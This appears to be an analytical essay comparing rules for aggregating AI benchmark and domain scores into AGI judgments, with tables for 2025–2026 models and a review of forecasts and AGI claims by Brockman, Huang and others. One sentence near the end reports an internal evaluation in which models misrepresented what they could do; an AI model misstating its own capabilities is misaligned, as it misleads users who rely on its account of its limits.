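Someone can call H.M. intelligent and still consistently deny that a machine with the same gap is AGI. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues requires a system to match the breadth of a well-educated adult. H.M. didn't meet that standard after his operation, because he couldn't learn a new colleague's name as an ordinary adult can. "Intelligent" doesn't mean "as broadly able as a typical adult", and only the second description is a reason to require a pass in every domain.

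There's also a practical reason to ask more of a machine than of a person. People have different weaknesses, so they can help each other, as H.M.'s family helped him. A company can run a million copies of one model, but they will all have the same gap and can't make up for it as a group, although people or other systems might.

The human cases are therefore strongest as an argument against scores that fall to zero when one ability is missing. They show that someone can lack ability in one domain and still have a great deal of general intelligence, yet the minimum and the harmonic mean would give that person a zero. They are a much weaker argument against the all-domains rule, provided that a "no" means only that a system isn't as broad as the standard requires.

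### How many people would pass?

One of Google DeepMind's example profiles is above the human median in all ten faculties, which may be a higher standard than it sounds. Half of people are above the median in any one faculty, but the share who are above it in all ten depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated.

If the abilities were independent, the share would be ½ to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 50%. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the share for n abilities is exactly 1/(n + 1).

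Set the average of each ability to zero, so that zero is also the median, and write a person's score in ability i as

xᵢ = (g + eᵢ) / √2

Here g is the part that all the person's abilities share, and eᵢ is the part specific to ability i. The parts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5.

The person is above the median in ability i when eᵢ is greater than −g, so they are above the median in every ability when −g is smaller than all of e₁ to eₙ. The normal distribution is symmetrical, so −g has the same distribution as g and as each eᵢ. Therefore −g and e₁ to eₙ are n + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −g is the smallest is 1/(n + 1).

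For ten abilities this is 1/11, or about 9%. The same reasoning applies to count rules. Since −g is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of abilities from 0 to 10. The chance of being above it in eight or more is therefore 3/11, or about 27%.

| Correlation between any two abilities | Average of the ten above its median | Above the median in at least eight | Above the median in all ten |
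|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 27% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible but slightly high. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual finding that a single component accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of cognitive tests. For ten equally correlated tests, that corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56, and between 4% and 11% of people would be above the median in all ten.

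So a machine that reached the median in every ability would do what roughly nine out of ten people in the comparison group can't. If the aim is to match a typical person, the pass mark should be much lower. With correlations of 0.5 between abilities, a typical person's worst ability out of ten is at about the 14th percentile, so half of people would pass in all ten if the mark were set there.

A median pass mark could still be a sensible milestone. But people who use it shouldn't describe it as the level of an ordinary adult, because most ordinary adults would fail it.

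### Why the rule matters less for people

Psychologists have added up scores from different abilities for decades without much argument about compensation. To calculate an IQ on the Wechsler tests, the examiner converts each subtest result to a scale with an average of 10, adds the scaled scores, and looks up the total in a table. A person who gets 13 in vocabulary and 7 in a puzzle test has the same total as someone who gets 10 in both.

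This causes so little trouble mainly because the positive manifold keeps most people's profiles fairly level. In the model with correlations of 0.5, people's average across the ten scores correlates at 0.90 with their minimum score. If the ten abilities were independent, that correlation would be only 0.54.

H.M.'s memory quotient was 45 points below his IQ, and profiles like his are rare. If the two scores each have a standard deviation of 15 and correlate at 0.5, the gap between them also has a standard deviation of 15, so a memory shortfall of 45 points or more would occur in about one person in 740. Psychologists who see such a gap usually rely on the separate scores rather than the total, much as Hendrycks and colleagues advise for AI.

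### From correlation to strictness

Fourati uses the same fact about people to reach the opposite conclusion. Fourati argues that the positive manifold implies that abilities reinforce one another instead of being independent, so averages across domains may overstate general competence. Fourati adds that a person's overall intelligence score reflects consistent adequacy across the core abilities.

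That last claim is mistaken about how the tests work. A summed score can be high even when one part is low. High overall scores usually go with adequate scores on the individual parts because people's abilities correlate, not because the formula requires it.

Non-compensation doesn't follow from correlation either. A correlation doesn't set the rate at which one ability offsets another in a score or show how abilities combine in practice. Two groups of people could have identical correlations between their abilities even if success at work depended on the sum of the abilities in one group and on the weakest ability in the other. Their test scores would look the same, so nobody could tell the groups apart without also measuring how they did at work.

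A correlation between abilities doesn't establish that they reinforce one another. Krakauer lists several other explanations that psychologists have proposed for the positive manifold, including that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. And if abilities do reinforce one another, that is hardly an argument against compensation, because strength in one ability would then help to raise another.

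The positive manifold makes strict rules less necessary, because an average seldom hides a very low score when abilities correlate strongly. A strict rule is most useful for a system that lacks the correlations Fourati starts from.

Fourati also cites evidence that poor working memory or slow processing can limit reasoning. This is a better premise because it concerns how abilities affect each other within one person. But such an effect has to be shown for each ability. H.M. lost nearly all of his ability to store new memories, yet he did better at arithmetic afterward than before.

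### Do the scores of AI models correlate?

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate even more strongly than people's test scores do. According to Krakauer, the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models accounted for about 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence, because the tests seemed to reflect mostly acquired knowledge.

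Krakauer then tracked how this changed over time, treating each model like a person taking four tests, which were benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. The first component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If its share of the variation is high, one number can largely replace the four scores.

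| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer interprets the first component's fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models were starting to specialize. The period's four models are far too few to show this, as Krakauer acknowledges. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the previous period's seven models to remove any real correlation, the first component still exceeded 64% about one time in 20, and this would happen more often with only four models.

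A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, is somewhat better evidence. The share fell from 92% in the year ending March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. But pooling all 19 models with complete results gives 90%, partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. Removing that trend lowers the figure to 77%.

More recent data don't show a collapse. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component explains 79.4% of the variance among frontier models, and cites a 2026 analysis by Kearns that found 72% using a different method. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies use different models and numbers of benchmarks, but they all suggest that a model that does well on one popular benchmark will usually do well on the others.

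Krakauer also reports that, after subtracting the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, and concludes that there is a trade-off between different kinds of ability. These correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own general level on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24.

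The benchmarks in Krakauer's analysis test knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, but none tests whether a model can remember something from one session to the next. High correlations between them therefore don't show that the choice of rule matters as little for models as it does for people.

Including such a test might not have helped. Scores must vary to correlate with anything, and they don't vary if every model scores zero in memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did. Similarly, if everyone had H.M.'s amnesia, people's scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning would still correlate, and no one could tell from those correlations that memory was missing.

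## How each rule grades and ranks actual models

Published results for real models show how often the choice of rule changes a ranking. Fourati applied the power means to four models from 2025, using 17 benchmark scores from Google DeepMind's evaluation report on its own Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmarks cover academic questions, mathematics, coding, tool use, images, video and long documents.

### Four models from 2025

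Fourati gives a coherence score only for Gemini 3 Pro, but anyone can calculate the other figures from the published results:

| Model | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 23.4 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 | 1.6 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 33 |

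Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on 16 of the 17 benchmarks and comes first under every rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro always comes last. Only the middle two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, change places, at an exponent of about 0.4. GPT-5.1 has the higher average and beats Sonnet on 13 benchmarks, but Sonnet is ahead on the other four.

The swap depends largely on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of how well a model understands computer screens. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Sonnet scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would lead again on the geometric mean (46 to 43) and the coherence score (42 to 40). It would still trail on the harmonic mean and the minimum because it scored 1.0% on MathArena Apex, the set of very hard math contest problems, and Sonnet scored 1.6%. Under those two rules, this 0.6-point gap outweighs GPT-5.1's lead on 13 of the other benchmarks.

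Removing ScreenSpot-Pro reverses the order of these two models under the coherence score, but removing any one benchmark would not reverse their order by average. For this pair, then, the average gives the more stable ordering when the list of benchmarks changes, although Fourati concludes that the coherence score is more stable. The low ScreenSpot-Pro score still matters to anyone who wants a model to operate a computer, and the average nearly hides it.

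All four models are now out of date, and OpenAI has fixed this weakness. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, lists ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for Astra. It also lists Astra's results on two more of Fourati's benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and the science test GPQA Diamond. Across these three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has an average of 36 and a geometric mean of 18, while Astra has 95 for both. The test conditions may differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain the increase.

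### Newer profiles based on CHC theory

A ten-domain profile of a 2026 model would be a better basis for comparing the rules than a collection of benchmarks. However, researchers were still using the GPT-5 profile in the second half of 2026. A September paper by Jolakoski and colleagues took its "frontier model" scores from that profile. The same month, AGI Society reviewed the evidence on Astra and noted that nobody had directly tested the model on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

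Their pooled scores for reasoning and knowledge leave out vision and hearing, and their formula lets a point of reasoning offset a point of knowledge. They also report what happens if the two long-term memory domains go into the reasoning group instead of the knowledge group, or are dropped. Applying three of the rules to their pairs of scores gives these results:

| Treatment of the two memory domains | Reasoning | Knowledge | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
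|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped with knowledge (their choice) | 46.7 | 66.0 | 56 | 56 | 47 |
| Grouped with reasoning | 36.0 | 96.7 | 66 | 59 | 36 |
| Left out | 46.7 | 96.7 | 72 | 67 | 47 |

Pooling the domains into two groups removes GPT-5's zero, so even its minimum score looks respectable. Moving the memory domains from one group to the other raises the average by 10 points and lowers the minimum by 11, although GPT-5's answers are the same. A reader who saw only one of these scores couldn't tell whether GPT-5 had done better or worse.

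### GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results

AGI Society picked out five of the benchmark results that OpenAI published for Astra. The launch page also gives results on the same benchmarks for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

| Benchmark or rule | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6 | 73.2 | 83.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
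| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 59.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 57.9 | 52.6 | 37.3 |
| AutomationBench (workflows across business apps) | 41.4 | 26.9 | 18.1 |
| **Average** | **66** | **56** | **52** |
| **Geometric mean** | **63** | **53** | **46** |
| **Harmonic mean** | **61** | **49** | **39** |
| **Minimum** | **41** | **27** | **18** |

These percentages aren't domain scores, and 100% doesn't represent a well-educated adult, so Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't mean it has 41% of an office worker's ability. Four of the five benchmarks test work on a computer, and none tests hearing or long-term memory. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting, so one model's five scores may come from different settings.

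Every rule ranks the three models in the same order. Astra was guaranteed to come first because it leads on all five benchmarks. The order of Opus 5 and Sol could have varied between rules, because Sol is better at the mathematics, but every rule ranks Opus 5 higher.

Changing the list of benchmarks has more effect than changing the rule. OpenAI's page also includes SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol scored 55.9% and Opus 5 12.5%. Adding this benchmark to the five puts Sol ahead of Opus 5 on the average (52 to 48), the geometric mean (47 to 41), the harmonic mean (41 to 33) and the minimum (18 to 12.5).

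Astra's average, geometric mean and harmonic mean are within about five points of one another, and a short calculation explains why. If A is the average of the scores and V is their variance (the average squared distance from A), then for a moderately uneven profile

Power mean ≈ A − (1 − p) × V / (2A)

We can derive this by writing each score as A(1 + d), where d is its proportional difference from the average. The values of d average zero, so the average of (1 + d)^p is approximately 1 + p(p − 1)v/2, where v is the average of d², or V/A². Taking the pth root and multiplying by A gives the formula.

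Astra's five scores have a variance of about 352, so the formula correctly predicts a geometric mean of about 63, from 66 − 352/(2 × 66). The formula also explains why the coherence score is usually close to the geometric mean: 1 − p averages 1 over exponents from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 for the geometric mean, where p = 0.

The approximation fails when a score is close to zero. For GPT-5's ten domains, it gives a geometric mean of 48, but the actual figure is 15, using Fourati's replacement for zeros. If an evaluator added a test of long-term memory storage to Astra's five benchmarks and Astra scored zero, its average would fall from 66 to 55 and its geometric mean from 63 to about 7, widening the gap between them from 3 points to 48. The harmonic mean and minimum would fall to zero.

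Much of the dispute about averages therefore depends on whether the list includes something a model can't do at all. The minimum is an exception because it can be far below the average even when no score is zero, as with Astra's minimum of 41.

Astra might not score zero for storage. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround, while an evaluator who tests the whole product might give it some credit. Whether Astra gets that credit could affect its score under the geometric mean more than all five benchmark results.

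### What leaderboards allow a model to offset

The best-known leaderboards are compensatory. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each. A model that failed every coding test could still score 75 out of 100. The nine tests within these categories have weights of 5% to 15%. AutomationBench has a weight of 5% and FrontierCode, a coding test, has 15%, so gaining three points on AutomationBench offsets losing one on FrontierCode.

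The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka publishes category scores next to the totals. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The geometric mean of the four is about 24. The highest score is about three times the lowest, but none is close enough to zero to pull the geometric mean far below the average.

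The index is much stricter within individual tasks. On AutomationBench, a model that breaks one of a task's rules gets no credit for that task, however much of the work it completes. On FrontierCode, code that fails any essential check scores zero. GDP.pdf, a test of long professional documents, requires a model to meet every criterion for a task, with about 13 criteria per task. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would pass only about half of the tasks.

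This combination makes sense for many users. Good formatting doesn't make up for a fatal error in a contract, but someone who needs contracts can ignore a model's low score in physics. However, the index still lets a model offset some serious faults. In one part of the general category, accuracy has 10% of the total weight and avoiding hallucinations has 5%, so one extra percentage point of accuracy offsets two extra points of hallucinations.

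The index couldn't easily switch to a strict rule, because a zero means different things on different tests. For one test of knowledge work, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis calculates an Elo rating, which is based on how often a model's work beats that of other models. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort is fixed at 1,000, so it scores 0.25. A model rated 500 scores zero because its work usually loses to GPT-5.5's, but it may still be able to do knowledge work.

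The index gives some abilities no weight. Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning, speech and languages other than English separately. The index doesn't measure long-term memory storage either. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks, but the model does each task in a fresh run and doesn't carry over its earlier work. For later weeks, it may get standard reference documents in place of its own. A model with no long-term memory storage therefore loses no points, and no aggregation rule applied to the index's results could reveal that the model lacks it.

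Astra's rank also depends on which tests are included. It leads Claude Opus 5 on all five benchmarks in the earlier table, but OpenAI's page lists it at 61.2 on a previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, behind Opus 5 (63.1) and two other Claude models.

#### Epoch's statistical index

The research group Epoch AI doesn't average percentages. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. It uses an item response model like those in mental testing, but treats each benchmark as a single question with a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

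Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three together from the published results and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

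A high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another, at a rate that depends mostly on the slopes. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI and a programming test called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, and one with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML. If a single model got both of those scores, and the two tests were equally noisy, its estimated capability would be about 148, closer to 150 than to 140 because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. In practice, Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model.

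A zero has a limited effect in this system because Epoch raises any score below 0.1% to 0.1%, and the penalty depends on how well the model was expected to do. A model at 130 has an expected ARC-AGI score of about 4%, so a zero there would barely lower its estimate, while a zero on an easy benchmark would lower it a lot. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

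Epoch AI also points out that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people. If every model scored zero on a test of memory storage, for example, the formula would treat the test as extremely difficult and the models' estimates would hardly change, even if most adults found the test easy. The minimum would instead give every model a zero, and neither result would help anyone choose between the models.

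Epoch AI partly addresses the problem of a single total by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, each index generally keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the main index and re-estimates each model's capability from one group of benchmarks. Together, the indices give a short profile of each model, but they cover only a few abilities.

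### Why local failures matter to users

Two theoretical papers from 2026 deal with jaggedness itself, one with its causes and the other with its consequences. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as distributing a limited amount of change across a model's parameters. Abilities that help most with the training objective get most of that change, and the others develop slowly unless they benefit from the same changes. Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they predict that making a model bigger without broadening its objective will leave its abilities uneven, and that adding training aimed at a neglected ability will improve it, possibly while weakening others.

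Shu and Wei measure jaggedness by the variance of a system's gains, so an improvement can count as jagged although it makes the system's profile more even. If GPT-5 gained 30 points in memory storage and nothing elsewhere, the variance of its ten domain scores would fall from 981 to 720, but the improvement would count as jagged because all of it went to one ability. Anyone using this measure to judge training therefore also needs to know where the system started.

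For users, the main difficulty is that they often can't tell which tasks a model will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* illustrates this with a bridge. The supports are things the model knows, and the spans between them, where it has to guess, are riskier the longer they are. Suppose half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average they experience is

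(0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 8) = 6.8 meters

Someone who considers any span over 6 meters too dangerous would wrongly accept this bridge because its spans average 5 meters. If the supports are instead placed at random, the span a walker is on at any moment is, on average, twice as long as the average span. In the model, a benchmark that weights every gap in a system's knowledge equally underestimates how much error users will encounter, because larger gaps contain more of their tasks.

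Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters and lower the experienced average to 3.4 meters. The walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Similarly, a better model can be safe enough for more purposes while its remaining failures stay just as concentrated.

This is a good argument against trusting a simple average, but it doesn't favor the minimum. The walker still needs an average, but one that weights each span by its share of the walk. A company that uses a model mostly for tasks involving memory should likewise give memory more weight. Under the minimum, the bridge's score would depend only on its 8-meter spans, even for someone who crosses only the short ones.

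A walker who can see the supports can use a bridge that would be too dangerous to cross blind, by crossing only the 2-meter spans. Knowing which tasks an AI system does reliably helps its users in the same way. A profile of domain scores gives some of that information, though a domain can contain both reliable and unreliable tasks. Users can learn the rest by experience, but the paper shows that this is slow when there are many kinds of task and reliability varies sharply between them.

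A jagged model is also safer to use if it is accurate about its own limits, though improving that accuracy might not change any of its domain scores. In one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it could do.

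## What each rule says about whether AGI has arrived or is near

The choice of rule seldom changes which of two models ranks higher, but it greatly affects claims about how near AGI is. The published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show this.

### A straight line through two scores

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. Over that time the average of the ten domain scores rose from 27 to 57, a little over one point a month. At the same rate, the remaining 43 points would take

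43 ÷ (30 ÷ 29) ≈ 41.6 months

and the average would reach 100 in early 2029. Doing the same with other rules gives very different dates:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | When a straight line reaches the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27 | 57 | Early 2029 |
| Domains with at least half the points | 2 | 5 | August 2029 |
| Fourati's coherence score | 7 | 24 | Mid-2036 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | Never |

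These dates are not forecasts. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that progress is steady. Small differences in grading also shift the dates. The line would reach 100 in September 2029 if the graders had given GPT-5 a total of 54, and in July 2028 if they had given it 60.

The caps on the domain scores are a bigger problem. Ten of the 30 points gained came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks, so later models can't improve on it there. Suppose that each domain keeps improving at its own rate until it reaches its cap. Reasoning gets there in 2026, auditory processing in 2027, general knowledge in 2028, visual processing in 2029 and working memory in 2032. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve between the two models, so their projected scores stay flat and the total never rises above 77. AGI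 therefore never arrives under this projection, although extending the total score at a steady rate from the same two profiles puts it in early 2029.

"Never" is no better a forecast than 2029, since developers are working on all three of those abilities. But it shows how much the 2029 date depends on new gains replacing the ones that have run out.

The minimum has no trend to extrapolate. It will stay at 0 until a developer gives a model some long-term memory storage, and then it could jump, though only to 30 if speed hasn't improved. The coherence score could also jump. Raising GPT-5's storage to 30% would more than double that score, so the 2036 date could easily be far too late.

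A third profile would be a useful check on the line through the averages. On that line, a model from September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, should score about 70.

### A forecast from the remaining gaps

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, look at the gaps instead of the trend. Adam Khoja is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, and Dan Hendrycks, its lead author, contributed to the essay. They distinguish ordinary research and engineering from a "standard breakthrough", like the first reasoning models in 2024, and from a paradigm shift on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This is their assessment of the seven domains where GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost many points:

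| Domain | Main gap in 2025 | Reason to expect progress | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Spatial reasoning; judging whether a video is physically plausible | On a spatial test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8% (people average 88.9%) | Ordinary |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding patterns in images | Top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the same puzzles as text | Ordinary |
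| Auditory processing | Accents, emotional sounds, delays | A startup's voice models beat those of the big companies, so the gap may reflect priorities | Ordinary |
| Speed | Slow with some sound, image and computer tasks | Speed improves every year | Ordinary |
| Working memory | Images and sound | On a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7% | Ordinary |
| Memory retrieval | GPT-5 hallucinated on over 30% of questions in a factual test | Anthropic's models hallucinated far less | Ordinary |
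| Memory storage | Models can't keep learning after training | The leading companies are working on it | Standard breakthrough |

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The straight-line projection reaches 95% in late summer 2028, so the two methods happen to give similar dates.

The forecast depends heavily on the threshold of 95. A model can't total more than 95 without earning more than half marks in every domain, so the forecast can't come true until some model has fairly good long-term memory, the ability whose timing Khoja and Hiscott consider the most uncertain. Khoja's odds for that breakthrough must therefore be at least as high as the odds for the whole forecast. With a threshold of 90, a model could qualify without storing anything, and by the essay's reasoning ordinary engineering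 would be enough.

A strict threshold also compounds the uncertainty about each domain. If a model had to close all seven gaps, and each had an independent 90% chance of closing by some date, the chance of closing them all would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The real chance should be higher, because a score above 95 allows small gaps and, as Khoja and Hiscott argue, general progress tends to raise many abilities together. Still, someone confident about each ability should be noticeably less confident about all of them.

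Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI" and later write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. GPT-5 did earn about half of the total points, but if its weakest ability determines its overall score, that score is zero.

Events since October 2025 support their optimism about reasoning. GPT-5 Pro solved about 18% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had solved about 96%. It is harder to say whether anyone has made the breakthrough in memory, partly because people disagree about whether a model's notes to itself count.

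In November 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to a report on Digg. His forecast is earlier than Khoja's, but the two don't have to conflict. A typical person would score well below 95% in some domains, so a system could match typical people in everything and still miss Khoja's threshold.

The wording of a survey question can by itself move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The dates are 69 years apart, though a machine that met the first condition ought to come close to meeting the second. The surveys predate today's models, so the dates mean little now, but the gap shows that people's answers can reflect the condition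 in the question only loosely.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closest to stating a rule in an April 2026 interview, five months before Astra's launch. He said he was "70-80% there" on whether AGI had arrived (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it would still be jagged, but with a floor of being able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

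That is close to an all-domains rule with a few exceptions. But it makes the percentage hard to interpret, because a system either reaches a floor or doesn't. The figure might be the share of tasks above the floor, or just an impression. Brockman conceded that where to draw the line was more a matter of feeling than science.

Astra's published results don't obviously reach that floor. For example, it completed only 41.4% of the office workflows in AutomationBench. Its success rate in everyday use could be higher, since benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, but "almost any" is a demanding standard.

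By September Brockman was also describing other people's standards. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A poll would test that claim better than a benchmark could. In the same interview Brockman treated it as unimportant whether a system stores memories in its parameters or writes them on a scratchpad, as long as it learns and adapts as people would expect. Someone who accepts this would give Astra credit for long-term memory where Hendrycks and colleagues would see a workaround, so the two could disagree about AGI even while using the same formula.

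Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman linked the start of the AGI era to Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment. Computer use is a single ability, but it makes many tasks possible, which may be why Brockman emphasized it.

OpenAI's official definitions of AGI differ on how much work a system must be able to do. Fortune describes a definition under which AGI could do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, while the company's charter, as quoted in Information Age, says "most" instead of "all". The first is an all-domains rule. The second is a count rule, under which a system could be useless at 49% of the work and still qualify.

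OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", the version Brockman relied on, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this meant, what the system had to be smarter at, and with which tools. Nobody can derive a rule from the phrase until OpenAI answers those questions.

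OpenAI no longer seems to need an exact answer to whether AGI has arrived. Reporters asked Brockman whether the company was formally declaring AGI. According to a New Stack account that Siegler quotes, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### Huang's "AGI has arrived"

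Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. He did not define AGI in the post, but in March he had defined it on Lex Fridman's podcast as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

The March definition is a single test of results, so any mix of abilities could pass it. A system with no long-term memory could keep records, and one that couldn't negotiate could hire somebody who can. The definition is therefore very compensatory, but also very demanding, because hardly any people have built such a company. The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build one remained hypothetical until a person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, had done it.

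The Next Web points out that Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and invested $30 billion in the company in February, but that this doesn't make Huang's claim false. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem, because without one the claim can't be checked. AGI Society found that neither Huang's statement nor Brockman's specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Marcus's reply and the bet

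Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also referred to his bet with Miles Brundage, in which an AI has to do at least eight of ten tasks.

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of shifting the debate. It says he helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then turned to a list of tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus has endorsed two standards with different rules. The definition requires full marks in every domain, whereas the list, which comes from his bet with Brundage, allows two failures. But the bet dates from December 2024, ten months before the definition, so Marcus didn't invent the list for Astra. He and Brundage also presented it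 as strong evidence of generality, not as a definition.

The two standards are easy to mix up. Roytburg uses the bet's list to illustrate what a well-educated adult can do, though the list includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which almost no well-educated adult can do. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not met the standard. His example was asking GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify, which it did, but with three hours of supervision. That shows a weakness in everyday work, but the model wasn't Astra, and moving playlists isn't on the bet's list.

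Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, these rates should rise by about as much. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of this to spending on AI. This test doesn't require choosing domains or a formula. But investors can be wrong, and if weak links delay the economic benefits of AI, rates could stay low for some time after a very capable system exists.

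### Why ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This is an all-domains rule over an open-ended list of skills, so no single benchmark could confirm that a system meets it. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

Astra met the efficiency part of the definition within the benchmark. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Games with fixed rules and goals can't show whether Astra would learn other things as efficiently.

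ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. It treats success in this setup as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and Astra fell short with a score of 62.7%. The Next Web reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, didn't think there was enough evidence for AGI yet.

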